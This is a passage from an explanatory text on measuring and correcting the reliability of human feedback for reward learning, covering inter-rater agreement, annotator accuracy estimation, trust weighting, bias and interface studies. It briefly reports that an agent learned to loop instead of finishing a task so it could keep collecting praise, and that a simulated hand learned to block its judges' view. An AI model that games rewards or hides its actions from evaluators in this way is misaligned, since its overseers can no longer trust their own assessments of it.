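Someone choosing at random among the five options would have chosen the same side 40% of the time, so slight preferences seem to carry some information. Strong preferences look more repeatable, as the Bradley-Terry model would predict. But with so few pairs, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if strength made no difference.

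The agreement was probably higher because the questions were people's own, which makes earlier answers easier to remember, and because the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences.

Because slight preferences were less consistent, the researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong ones, which left 291 of 673 preferences. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of these, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat agreement. But a model could score higher than the repeat agreement, which compares two answers that may both contain errors. A model that always predicted the person's true preference would add no error of its own. By the formula above, 73.9% agreement corresponds to about 85% accuracy, so a perfect model might do considerably better.

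### Finding out why an answer changed

A changed answer can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | Where the changes tend to fall | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | On easy and hard pairs alike | Add pairs with obvious answers | Retrain the person or give their answers less weight |
| Near-tie | On pairs with little difference | Ask how strong the preference is | Record the pair as equal or nearly equal |
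| Preference formed on the spot | On pairs where each clip is better in a different way | Ask about each quality separately | Make the question more specific |
| Change of mind | On many pairs, in the same direction | Ask a third time | Use the later answers, or model the change |

Suppose ten people answer the same 20 cup queries twice and change 40 answers in all. If 30 of the changes fall on four queries, the clips in those queries are probably close or hard to judge. If one person made ten of the changes, that person may have been guessing. A pair of identical clips is a useful extra check because the right answer is "equal".

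*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a similar contrast in how people disagreed when labelling the sentiment of political texts in Setswana. In every batch, they most often confused "negative" with "neutral", which the researchers attributed to indirect language. In some later batches, confusion rose across all the labels, which the researchers took as a sign that the labelling had got worse.

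Answer times can also help, but only alongside other evidence. A changed answer given very quickly on an easy pair suggests carelessness, while one given slowly on a close pair suggests the person struggled to choose.

The designer can detect a preference formed on the spot by asking about one quality at a time. If a person keeps changing their answer about which landing is better, but always says that clip A is gentler and clip B is quicker, asking only about gentleness should make the answers more stable. If those answers also change, the two landings may be equally gentle, or the person may not be looking carefully.

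Asking a third time helps to identify a real change of mind. If the first two answers differ because of independent errors, exactly one is right, and each is equally likely to be. The third answer will then match the second half the time, however accurate the person is. After a lasting change of mind, it should match the second much more often. If the person judges 20 such pairs a third time, independent errors alone would produce 15 or more matches with the second answer only about 2% of the time.

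Some apparent changes are only differences in timing. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) examines texts in which one person labelled the function of each passage several times. In some texts, the person used much the same sequence of labels each time but often started a label one passage earlier or later. Similar shifts could occur when someone presses thumbs down while watching the arm move. If they press as the cup tips on the first viewing and half a second later on the second, a strict comparison would record two changed answers, so the scoring should allow a short window around each press.

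These checks don't always give a clear result. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a person with no preference and a person with a very unstable one can give the same pattern of answers. A third answer that matches the second doesn't prove that the person changed their mind after thinking it over, because they may have become tired and stayed tired, or raised their standards as the arm improved.

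## Estimating who can be trusted when no answer key exists

When several people answer the same queries, a designer can estimate how reliable each person is from how often they agree with the others. But people who favour the same button will often agree by chance, so the designer first has to correct for that.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa can correct for chance in the agreement between two people, just as it does for one person's repeated answers. Suppose each person presses thumbs up on 90% of clips, so chance agreement is again 82%. If they agree on 85% of clips, their agreement exceeds chance by 3 of a possible 18 percentage points, and kappa is only 0.17. If each had pressed thumbs up half the time, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. For more than two people, researchers use related statistics such as Fleiss's kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha if some answers are missing.

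Kappa can be low even when people judge well. If two people each judge 90% of clips correctly and make independent errors, their kappa is 0.64 when half of the clips are good, but 0.39 when 90% are good. Kappa can therefore fall during training simply because the arm has improved, so it is safest to compare kappas only between sets with a similar mix of good and bad clips.

Comparisons mostly avoid this problem. If the system puts the better clip on the left half the time, and people have no habit of favouring one side, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × agreement − 1.

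### Recovering accuracy from agreement

The same quantity can reveal how accurate each person is. Suppose every query has two options and one right answer, and two people are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Rearranging gives:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The term 2q − 1 measures how much better a person does than guessing. It is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses, and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

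Two people give one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Agreement of 74% could come from people who are right 90% and 80% of the time, or from two people who are each right about 85% of the time. A third person makes it three equations with three unknowns. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer the same cup queries:

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
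| Ana and Cleo | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cleo | 56% | 0.12 |

Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of her edge, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Her edge is therefore 0.8, which means she is right 90% of the time. Ben's edge is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and Cleo's is 0.16/0.8 = 0.2, so their accuracies are 80% and 60%.

These estimates can improve the answers. A majority vote of the three would be right 88% of the time, less often than Ana alone. A better rule multiplies the odds of each person's answer by q/(1 − q), which is 9 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 1.5 for Cleo. If Ana picks clip A and the other two pick clip B, the odds are 9 to 6 in favour of A, a probability of 60%.

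Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, used this three-person calculation and added a confidence interval for each person's error rate. The intervals matter because the estimates can be very unstable. Over 100 shared queries, Ben and Cleo's 56% agreement could plausibly reflect a long-run rate from 46% to 65%. The formula would put Ana's accuracy at 81% if they had agreed on 60% of the queries, and at 99% if they had agreed on 54%.

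The estimates are unstable because Cleo's answers are close to guesses. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses the same calculation to combine noisy labels, and its upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the smallest edge. Halving that edge makes the bound 32 times larger, while quadrupling the number of examples only cuts the bound in half. Actual errors can be much smaller than the bound, but it makes sense to compare people with the most accurate partners available.

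People in a larger group don't all have to answer the same queries. To assess one person, *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) divides the others into pairs, applies the three-person method with each pair, and combines the results. Each group of three must still have answered enough of the same queries.

### When people make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that people make errors independently. An overhead camera that hides the cup's drop would break this assumption. Suppose it makes all three people choose the wrong clip in 20% of pairs, and each is right 90% of the time on the rest. Any two of them will agree on about 86% of pairs, and the formula will put their accuracy at 92%, when it is actually 72%. Adding more people who watch the same camera footage would not reveal the problem.

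Hard queries cause a milder version of this problem, because everyone is more likely to err on them. Joglekar and colleagues found this in all three of their real datasets (photo comparisons, questions about images, and students' grades for each other's work). They repeatedly chose three people at random and checked whether the confidence intervals contained each person's measured error rate. For the two image datasets, the intervals did so at least as often as they should have. For the grading data, they were slightly too narrow, but only at confidence levels below 70%.

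This is encouraging, but the researchers took the majority answer as correct for the image questions, so they would have missed any mistake that most people shared. The other two datasets had independent answers to check against.

Agreement between people, like repeat agreement, would be the same if everyone's accuracy were reversed, with Ana, Ben and Cleo right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Joglekar and colleagues rule this out by assuming everyone does better than chance. A designer can check that assumption with a few easy pairs.

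In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) extended the idea to training agents from a crowd's comparisons. Their method measures how each pair of people's answers vary together, finds the weights that best account for these patterns, and takes a weighted vote on each query. More accurate people get larger weights. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, most of whom made errors on 15% to 40% of queries. In most cases, agents trained on the weighted votes did better than agents trained on majority votes or on any one person's answers. The advantage was largest when people's error rates differed widely.

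Everyone in these crowds answered every query, which takes many answers. In the cup task, seven people could use all 700 answers on 100 pairs of clips.

### Advise: using a person's accuracy during training

A system can avoid collecting several answers to each query if it can check people's answers against something else, such as the agent's own experience of a programmed reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) laid the groundwork for this with Advise, a method in which a person marks the agent's actions as right or wrong.

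Most methods at the time converted such signals into rewards, such as +1 and −1, so the designer had to guess how large to make them. Advise treats each signal as evidence about which action is best. It needs only the trainer's accuracy C, the probability that a signal is right. The researchers call this "consistency", but it doesn't measure whether someone repeats their answers.

Take a state in which the arm can either lower the cup or let go, and exactly one of these is right. If lowering the cup has received D more positive signals than negative ones, then:

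P(lowering is right) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

Each positive signal multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each negative one divides them by the same factor. At C = 0.8, that factor is 4, so two more positive signals than negative ones give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. At C = 0.6, the factor is 1.5 and the same lead gives only 69%. With this less accurate trainer, passing 94% would take a lead of seven signals.

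The agent then multiplies this result by what it has learned from the programmed reward. If it estimates from its own experience that lowering has a 20% chance of being right, the odds are 1 to 4. Two positive signals at C = 0.8 raise the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often the teacher gave feedback and how often the feedback was right. In all eight tests, Advise did about as well as or better than an agent without feedback. Each of the three other methods did worse than that agent in at least one test, because settings that suited accurate feedback gave too much influence to inaccurate feedback.

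The researchers also gave Advise the wrong value of C for a teacher who was right 80% of the time. When C was set to 55%, the agent almost ignored the feedback and lost most of its benefit. Setting C to 100% sped up learning in both games, although the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. The games' own scores probably helped the agent recover from bad advice, a safeguard that a system lacks if it learns its whole reward from people.

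Advise also assumes that every signal is independent evidence. If someone misunderstands the task and approves the same wrong action ten times, then with C = 0.8 the formula gives odds of more than a million to one that the action is right.

### Estimating accuracy while the agent learns

Griffith and colleagues left the problem of estimating C during training to future work. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) addressed it in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. The agent could work out how accurate a trainer was if it knew which actions were right, but it could judge the actions better if it knew the trainer's accuracy. The method starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the trainer's accuracy and estimating which actions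 are right.

Suppose a trainer has approved lowering the cup eight times and disapproved twice, and the arm's own experience gives lowering a 70% chance of being right.

1. The method starts with C = 0.5. At that value the signals carry no information, so the chance that lowering is right stays at 70%.
2. If lowering is right, eight of the ten signals were right. If it is wrong, two were. The expected share of right signals is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, which becomes the new C.
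3. At C = 0.62, the lead of six positive signals raises the chance that lowering is right to 98%.
4. The expected share of right signals is now 79%. One more round brings it to 80%, where it settles.

The agent does this for the states and actions it meets and keeps a running average for each trainer. It gives more weight to estimates from states where the trainer has given more feedback and the agent has learned larger values.

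This result depends heavily on the arm's own experience. If that experience had put the chance that lowering was right at 30%, the same ten signals would have given C = 20%. The programmed reward is in effect a rough answer key, so early in training, when the agent has learned little from it, a good trainer can look like a bad one.

The method combines feedback from several trainers by multiplying the odds from each. This makes use of even a trainer who is usually wrong. A positive signal from someone who is right 20% of the time divides the odds by 4, just as a negative signal from someone who is right 80% of the time would.

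Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%. Each commented on about a fifth of the agent's actions. The estimates of the trainers' accuracies all settled close to the true values, and the agent did better than one that assumed every trainer was 80% accurate and one that had no feedback. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. Wrongly assuming 80% accuracy instead of estimating it severely harmed learning.

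### Allowing for uncertainty about a trainer

A single value for C doesn't show whether it was estimated from five signals or five hundred. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent instead keeps a probability distribution over each trainer's accuracy. It estimates these distributions by variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one.

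The distribution for each trainer depends on two running counts, of right and wrong signals. The method updates them as follows:

1. It starts with the agent's current policy as its belief about which action is best in each state.
2. It uses this belief to work out how many of each trainer's signals were probably right and wrong, across all states.
3. It adds these numbers to the trainer's starting counts, which gives a new distribution for their accuracy.
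4. It uses the new distributions to revise its belief about the best actions, giving more weight to more accurate trainers.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the results stop changing, and uses the final belief to choose the agent's next action.

The starting counts reflect how accurate the designer expects trainers to be before any feedback arrives. The researchers used 90 right and 10 wrong for every trainer. If someone then gives 20 signals and the method judges eight of them right, their estimated accuracy falls only from 90% to 82%. After 200 signals with the same proportion judged right, it would be 57%. High starting counts keep a few unlucky signals from greatly lowering a good trainer's estimate, but they also leave a bad trainer influential for longer.

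In Pac-Man, the researchers compared this method with an agent that always assumed the trainer was 80% accurate, while the true accuracy was 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The agent that estimated accuracy did well in all four cases, while the other did poorly whenever the true accuracy wasn't 80%. But when it was 80%, the agent that assumed so had the best result overall. An agent needs feedback to estimate accuracy well, so a designer who already knows a trainer's accuracy should use that figure.

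Erskine and colleagues also applied the whole method to insulin dosing for a simulated child, adolescent and adult with type 1 diabetes. Five simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%, commented on about 10% of the agent's decisions. With feedback on randomly chosen decisions, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range rose from 37% to 50% for the child, from 46% to 70% for the adolescent and from 61% to 80% for the adult. Choosing decisions by the agent's uncertainty instead raised these shares further. The researchers didn't run this task without the accuracy estimates, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from them.

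All the trainers in both studies were programs that gave the right answer but flipped it at random a fixed share of the time, whereas people's errors are rarely spread so evenly.

### People who are reliable only in some situations

Someone may know exactly how the robot arm should grip a cup but have no idea how hard it can safely press down. Suppose three quarters of their advice is about gripping and is right 95% of the time, and the rest is about pressing and is right 50% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 84%, which is too low for their advice on gripping and much too high for their advice on pressing.

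Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimated trust separately for each state. Their method, LUNAA, gives advice three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Consistency** is high if the person has usually recommended the same action in that state. It is 1 if all of the last ten recommendations match, 0.6 if eight do, and 0 if five or fewer do.
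- **Retrospective optimality** compares the best total reward that followed this advice with the best and worst that followed any advice.
- **Behavioural cues** are the person's response time and facial movements, which may show that they are unsure.

The agent's trust is the lowest of the three scores, so one low score is enough to lower it. The agent also trusts its own policy more as training goes on.

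In a simulated grid world, advice was correct everywhere except in one state. When the wrong advice varied, the first two scores helped the agent learn faster than a method that only increased its trust in its own policy over time. When the wrong advice was always the same, the scores gave no clear advantage, and the agent learned more slowly than it would have without advice. Simulated behavioural cues solved the problem, but the researchers had programmed the cues to match the errors 95% of the time.

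They then asked 28 people to advise a robot that sorted objects into boxes. In one task, the objects and boxes had matching colours, but the right box depended on weight, which people couldn't see. As the researchers intended, people gave good advice about approaching and grasping objects and much worse advice about where to put them. Agents trained on the recorded advice again learned faster with LUNAA's first two scores than with trust that changed only with time.

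Response times were a good sign of whether people were unsure, but not of whether they were wrong. When people got no feedback about their choices, they seemed confident that colour mattered. Their median time for choosing a box was 1.60 seconds, slightly less than the 1.81 seconds they took for other advice. In another task, where people knew that weight mattered, they took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for an unfamiliar object and 1.17 seconds for a familiar one. Facial movements did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

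Tracking trust separately for each state also leaves little evidence for each one. A robot arm with a camera will rarely be in exactly the same state twice, so a designer would have to group similar states, for example by the stage of the task.

### Keeping, reducing or reversing someone's influence

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) extends these ideas to comparisons, and needs neither a programmed reward nor several people answering the same query. It replaces β in the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate trust value for each person, from −1 to 1. The system learns from a person's answers as given when the value is positive, and largely ignores them when it is near zero. When the value is negative, the system learns the opposite of the person's answers, which would help if someone had misread the instructions and was picking the worse clip.

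The system learns the trust values and the reward model together. It starts with equal trust values for everyone and the same reward for every clip, so the first adjustments follow the majority. It then raises the trust values of people whose answers match the rewards learned so far and lowers those of people whose answers contradict them.

This method works only if the majority is right. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so no one can tell from the data alone which version is correct. In simulations, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable people and one who was consistently wrong, but failed in all 200 runs with one reliable person and three who were consistently wrong. People who answered at random mattered much less. With ten people in various mixtures, the method succeeded about 99% of the time as long as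 reliable people outnumbered those who were consistently wrong.

The method's success also depended heavily on its starting point. When it started with large random rewards, it succeeded in only 36% of runs with three reliable people and one who was consistently wrong.

On a simulated robot sweeping task with that mixture of people, the resulting policy succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. A standard method that treated everyone as equally reliable almost never succeeded, and one that filtered out individual suspicious answers did about half as well as the new method. The gap between the methods was smaller when the fourth person answered at random instead. Answers from someone who is always wrong can be more informative than guesses, once the system learns to reverse them.

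Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, worked with real people's comparisons of chatbot answers. For each person, they estimated the probability of each verdict when the first answer is really better, when the second is, and when neither is. These probabilities can reveal habits that a single accuracy figure would not, such as calling too many pairs equal. Like Yamagata and colleagues, they used expectation-maximisation, alternating between estimating the correct verdicts and estimating each person's probabilities.

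In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs judged by 227 people, the average reliability score was 0.65, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs, so those scores reflected a lack of data more than poor judgment. Dismissing everyone who scored below 0.4 would have removed many people without good evidence that they were unreliable.

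The method also classified 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, and removed them from training. It then gave less weight to pairs on which reliable people disagreed, though even an evenly split pair kept at least half the weight of a unanimous one. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, one language model's win rate against a reference model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but it was 42.5% without the reliability estimates. The gains varied, and some combinations of model and training method did slightly worse on some measures.

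A second test used HelpSteer2, a dataset that doesn't record who gave each answer, so each answer's position in the record stood in for the person's identity. Training results improved there too, but the reliability scores may not describe any actual person. Collecting a name or code with every answer takes almost no effort and avoids this uncertainty.

### When the dissenter is not mistaken

All these methods can mistake a difference in values for an error. Suppose nine people prefer whichever landing is gentler and one prefers whichever is quicker, and the gentler landing is slower in 70% of pairs. The tenth person will disagree with the others 70% of the time. A method that looks for unreliable people would estimate the tenth person's accuracy at about 30%, and one that reverses answers would treat their votes for speed as votes for gentleness. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing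 a dissenter's answers could override a valid preference.

One reply is that dissent and carelessness leave different patterns. People who guess disagree with everyone, including each other, but people who share a minority view agree among themselves. Chhan and colleagues assume that at least 51% of the crowd wants the same thing, and use the weights from their method to look for groups that consistently differ from it. Their simulations suggest that this can identify minority views without any known answers. It won't work for a single dissenter, who has nobody to agree with, but repeated queries and easy reference pairs can help:

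| Person | Repeated queries | Agreement with the majority | Upright cup against smashed cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Changes about half of their answers | About half the time | Right about half the time |
| Has the buttons reversed | Changes few answers | Rarely | Almost always wrong |
| Prefers speed to gentleness | Changes few answers | Depends on how often the two conflict | Almost always right |

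Only the person with the reversed buttons should have their answers reversed, and it would be better to ask them first.

Another approach, used in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), is to treat the share of people who prefer each option as the truth to be estimated, rather than assume a single right answer. If 70% of people prefer clip A, a model should predict 70%, and the other 30% aren't wrong. Estimating the share accurately requires many people to answer each query. With ten people, the estimate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and with 100 people by about 5. The share also doesn't show whether 30% of people firmly prefer clip B or everyone would choose it 30% of the time.

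Huang and colleagues defend treating a "true" preference as a statistical summary of many people's answers, not as a claim that one answer is objectively correct. Such a summary is reasonable when people broadly want the same thing, but if it gives less weight to people who disagree with the majority, it will still move the agent further towards what the majority wants. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the usual practice of combining answers assumes a true signal exists, and that researchers don't yet have the tools to tell how well this assumption holds for a given answer.

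Mixed preferences may already be making real human feedback harder to learn from. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that none of the reward-learning methods it tested fitted a set of crowdsourced human preferences well, although its new method had done well with simulated answers generated from a single reward. The researchers suspect that the crowd held several different preferences, but they did not test this.

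Yamagata and colleagues suggest treating a low reliability estimate as a reason to investigate. The trainer may need clearer instructions, or the trainer may be right and the programmed reward wrong. In the cup task, the designer could show the tenth person a few pairs on which they disagreed with everyone else and ask what they were looking for. If the answer is speed, the designer can collect separate preferences about speed and gentleness, and decide openly how much each should count.

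## Finding errors that repetition does not reveal

A person can also make the same mistake every time, and then their answers will look perfectly steady. Suppose a clip of the robot arm has a reference score of 6 out of 10, and someone who sees it five times rates it 8, 8, 7, 8 and 9. Their average is 8, so they have a bias of +2. Their ratings also scatter slightly around that average. The variance, which is the average squared distance from it, is 0.4. The mean squared error measures how far the ratings fall from the reference score, and it combines the two:

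Mean squared error = bias² + variance = 2² + 0.4 = 4.4

A repeat test would detect only the 0.4, although bias causes 91% of the error.

A rater who adds 2 points to every clip does little harm, because the clips stay in the same order. The extra points matter mainly if the system mixes these ratings with those of a stricter rater, or if the learner treats zero as a neutral score. A bias that depends on the clip's content is worse. If someone rates slow landings 2 points too high and quick ones 2 points too low, their average error may be zero, but the arm will learn to be slow.

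### Building a reference set

For gentleness, the labels in the reference set can come from the force sensor under the table. Without a sensor, several experts could score the clips independently, using slow motion and a side view, and the designer could keep only the clips they agree on. This selection leaves out the hardest cases, and the experts may share a bias of their own.

The reference clips should separate qualities that usually occur together. Slow landings tend to be gentle, so the designer needs some clips of slow, rough landings and some of quick, gentle ones. As with repeats, people shouldn't be able to tell the reference clips from ordinary queries. As the arm improves, the designer should add clips that are harder to judge, because people who judge a dropped cup correctly may still misjudge a slight wobble.

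The necessary size depends on the bias the designer wants to detect. If a person's errors have a standard deviation of s from clip to clip, then an 80% chance of detecting a bias of b, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 8 × (s/b)² clips. With s = 1.5 points:

| Bias to detect | Reference clips needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 18 |
| 0.5 points | 72 |
| 0.25 points | 288 |

These must be different clips. Five ratings of one clip can't show whether the person is generous in general or just likes that landing.

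Comparisons need larger sets, because each answer is only right or wrong. If someone is right on 90% of pairs in which the gentler arm is also slower, but on only 60% of pairs in which it is quicker, about 32 pairs of each kind will usually reveal the difference. If they are right on 80% of the second kind, it takes about 200 pairs of each, and those 400 answers are more than half of the project's 700. A small project can pool several people's answers to look for a shared bias, but it can't detect small biases in each person.

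Metz and colleagues suggest using the measured bias to correct later feedback, for example by subtracting 2 points from a generous person's ratings. The correction works only while the bias stays the same, so the designer has to keep checking it.

### Looking for bias when there is no right answer

Metz and colleagues acknowledge that bias is hard to measure when people's feedback is the only source of reward, such as when the arm has to move in a friendly way. But a designer can still test for bias by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the answers change. If the same clip wins 60% of its comparisons when shown on the left of the screen and 45% when shown on the right, position is affecting the answers, regardless of which movement is friendlier.

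This method finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for. It also requires judging what is irrelevant. If people prefer the arm when its motors are silent, that preference may be a bias in a study of gentleness but valid in a study of what people want at home.

A designer can also collect two kinds of feedback that are likely to have different biases, such as ratings and comparisons of the same clips. Even if the ratings are generous, both should put the clips in the same order. If they don't, at least one reflects something other than the quality being judged.

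### More praise than blame

People who give good/bad signals often praise more than they criticise. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) reports significantly more positive than negative feedback overall, and for five of 14 trainers individually. These counts don't prove bias, because the agent may have deserved the praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) describes stronger evidence from Knox and Stone, who found that 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that was playing Tetris terribly.

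The designer can test for this by showing a trainer equal numbers of good and bad reference clips and counting the thumbs up for each. A trainer might press thumbs up on 95% of the good clips and 40% of the bad ones. A thumbs up from this trainer multiplies the odds that a clip is good by 2.4 (0.95/0.40), while a thumbs down multiplies the odds that it is bad by 12 (0.60/0.05). A method such as Advise, which uses a single accuracy figure for each trainer, would treat the two signals as equally strong evidence.

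Excess praise is particularly harmful if the agent treats it as a reward to collect. Suppose a person praises the arm each time it lowers the cup and stays silent when it lifts the cup again. The arm can collect more reward by lowering and lifting the cup forever than by finishing the task. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found this problem in a simulated grid (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). When a simulated teacher rewarded every correct step, a standard algorithm that maximised total reward learned to avoid ending the attempt.

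### Signals that arrive late

People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds will make 6 to 24 more decisions in that time. If a person gives a thumbs down because a cup is tipping, the system could apply it to the arm's later action of letting go. More signals with the same delay would only make the system more confident about the wrong moment.

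A designer can measure each person's response delay by showing clips with an obvious event at a known time, such as a cup hitting the table, and asking the person to press a button when they see it. The system can then spread each feedback signal over the actions that could have prompted it. TAMER, an early method for training agents with praise and criticism, does this with a probability distribution over recent actions. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes later work that estimates the trainers' own delay distributions.

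When people take control of a robot to correct it, the delay can be much longer, because they may be distracted or wait to see if the robot recovers. A driver who takes over just before a car hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to avoid drifting off the road. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot, using a simulated expert and datasets of equal size. It defined delay by how much error built up before the expert stepped in. The robot's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

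The researchers also had human experts supervise a simulated car. After each takeover, the experts rated its timing on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. A method that used these labels cut the share of motorway runs ending in a crash or similar failure from 85% to 34%. The failure rate was 50% without some extra unsupervised driving data and 58% with less precise labels. At a busy junction, the method reduced failures only from 45% to 40%.

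Zhu and colleagues suggest that delays may grow as people come to trust the agent. A delay measured at the start of training could therefore be too short by the end.

### Position, time and length

If the system randomly places each clip on the left or right, a test for position bias needs no reference set. Over 700 answers, someone with no side preference should have a 95% chance of picking the left clip between 324 and 376 times. Someone who is unsure about a fifth of the pairs and always picks left on those will pick left about 420 times.

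*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) gives an example of position bias, although its judges were AI models. They ranked five answers at a time, so the answer in each position should have ranked first 20% of the time. The actual rates ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%. That spread is small, but with 15,000 rankings, chance can't explain it. Shuffling the order for each judgment turns a bias that could favour one model into random error, though position still affects how individual answers are ranked.

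Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that long or distressing work could also gradually change what people reward. People working under the same conditions might all shift the same way, so their agreement would not reveal the change. The researchers note that public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what people saw beforehand. A designer who records these can show some reference pairs early in a session and others late, in random order, and compare the errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found some evidence of bias in existing data, describing the inconsistency in the two datasets they examined as systematic and in one direction.

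People may also prefer answers that are longer or sound more expert. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common sources of error in preference data, including a preference for longer answers because they look more helpful and a preference for fluent answers that are wrong. It recommends controlling for length for the first problem and using fact-checking or expert labels for the second.

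The AI judges chose the longer answer in 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. This may be a bias, or the longer answers may contain more useful information. To find out, the designer has to change the length without changing the substance. In the cup task, people could compare two copies of the same landing, one preceded by an elaborate sweep of the arm. If they are judging only gentleness, neither copy should win much more than half the time.

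### What the clip does not show

People can't correct for what they never see. For example, the simulated hand learned to block its judges' view of an object. A clip that ends before the cup stops rocking could cause a similar error.

The designer can use a second camera to test whether the viewing angle affects people's answers. People judge 200 similar pairs a second time, 100 from the original angle and 100 from the side. If they change 10 answers in the first group and 25 in the second, ordinary inconsistency can account for about 10 of the 25, and the new view probably caused the rest. A force sensor could then show whether the changed answers were better.

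### Can a better interface reduce the errors?

Two recent experiments tested whether changing how a system asks for feedback can improve that feedback. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied people comparing chatbot answers, who may miss important differences between two long texts. In its interface, a language model breaks each answer into short claims, such as "He has directed two short films". The interface fades claims that seem less relevant and draws links between similar claims in the two answers. People can still read the full texts.

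The researchers asked 160 people to make five comparisons with this interface and five with an ordinary one. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the crowdworkers' label for the same pair in an existing dataset.

| | Ordinary interface | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | – | 18 seconds longer |

The gain of 4.7 percentage points is about one more matching answer in every 21 comparisons. The gain was 6.4 points when the researchers left out people who were completely certain. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the fading.

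These figures come from only ten pairs of answers, and they measure agreement with crowdworkers, who can be wrong. Shi and colleagues limited one likely bias by leaving out pairs in which the answers' lengths differed by more than 30 words. But if the original crowdworkers trusted confident mistakes, someone who noticed the mistakes would be scored as less accurate. The researchers found that DxHF made people's answers less variable and closer to the consensus, and they recognise that the interface could add bias. If the software fades an important claim, everyone may overlook it. A designer could test for this by fading different claims for different people.

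In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared six interfaces in a study of 360 people. They had run the study by 2022 but published it in October 2026. Half the participants helped software summarise news articles, and the other half helped it adjust the colours of photographs. The software produced new results after each round of feedback until the participant was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

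| Interface | What people did |
|---|---|
| Single rating | Rated one result at a time |
| Pair | Chose the better of two, or called them equal |
| Several ratings | Rated several results side by side |
| Strict ranking | Put several results in order, without ties |
| Ranking with ties | Put several results in order, with ties |
| Ranking with distances | Placed several results on a labelled scale, with ties |

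People who rated one result at a time needed more rounds than those who chose between two. Ranking several results took longer per round than choosing between two, but not significantly longer per result. In the summary task, the researchers' model implies that leaving out the option to record ties made people choose "I don't know" about six times as often.

The researchers recommend ranking with distances, or choosing between pairs when speed matters most. In the photo task, people who ranked with distances rated the clarity of their feedback 14 points higher out of 100 than people who chose between pairs, but they were no more satisfied with the results. Ranking with distances also scored highest on the study's main measures of how much people valued the photos. In the summary task, the differences between it and the other two ranking interfaces could have been due to chance.

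Those main measures came from the participants' own feedback, so an interface that made people more generous would also have scored well. For the summaries, Ou and colleagues had an outside standard, the overlap with a summary written by a person. They used four measures of this overlap to compare the "ranking with distances" interface with the five others. Only one of the 20 comparisons was statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. The study therefore helps designers choose an interface that people find clear, but it doesn't show which one produces the most accurate feedback.

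### Feedback that depends on the agent's progress

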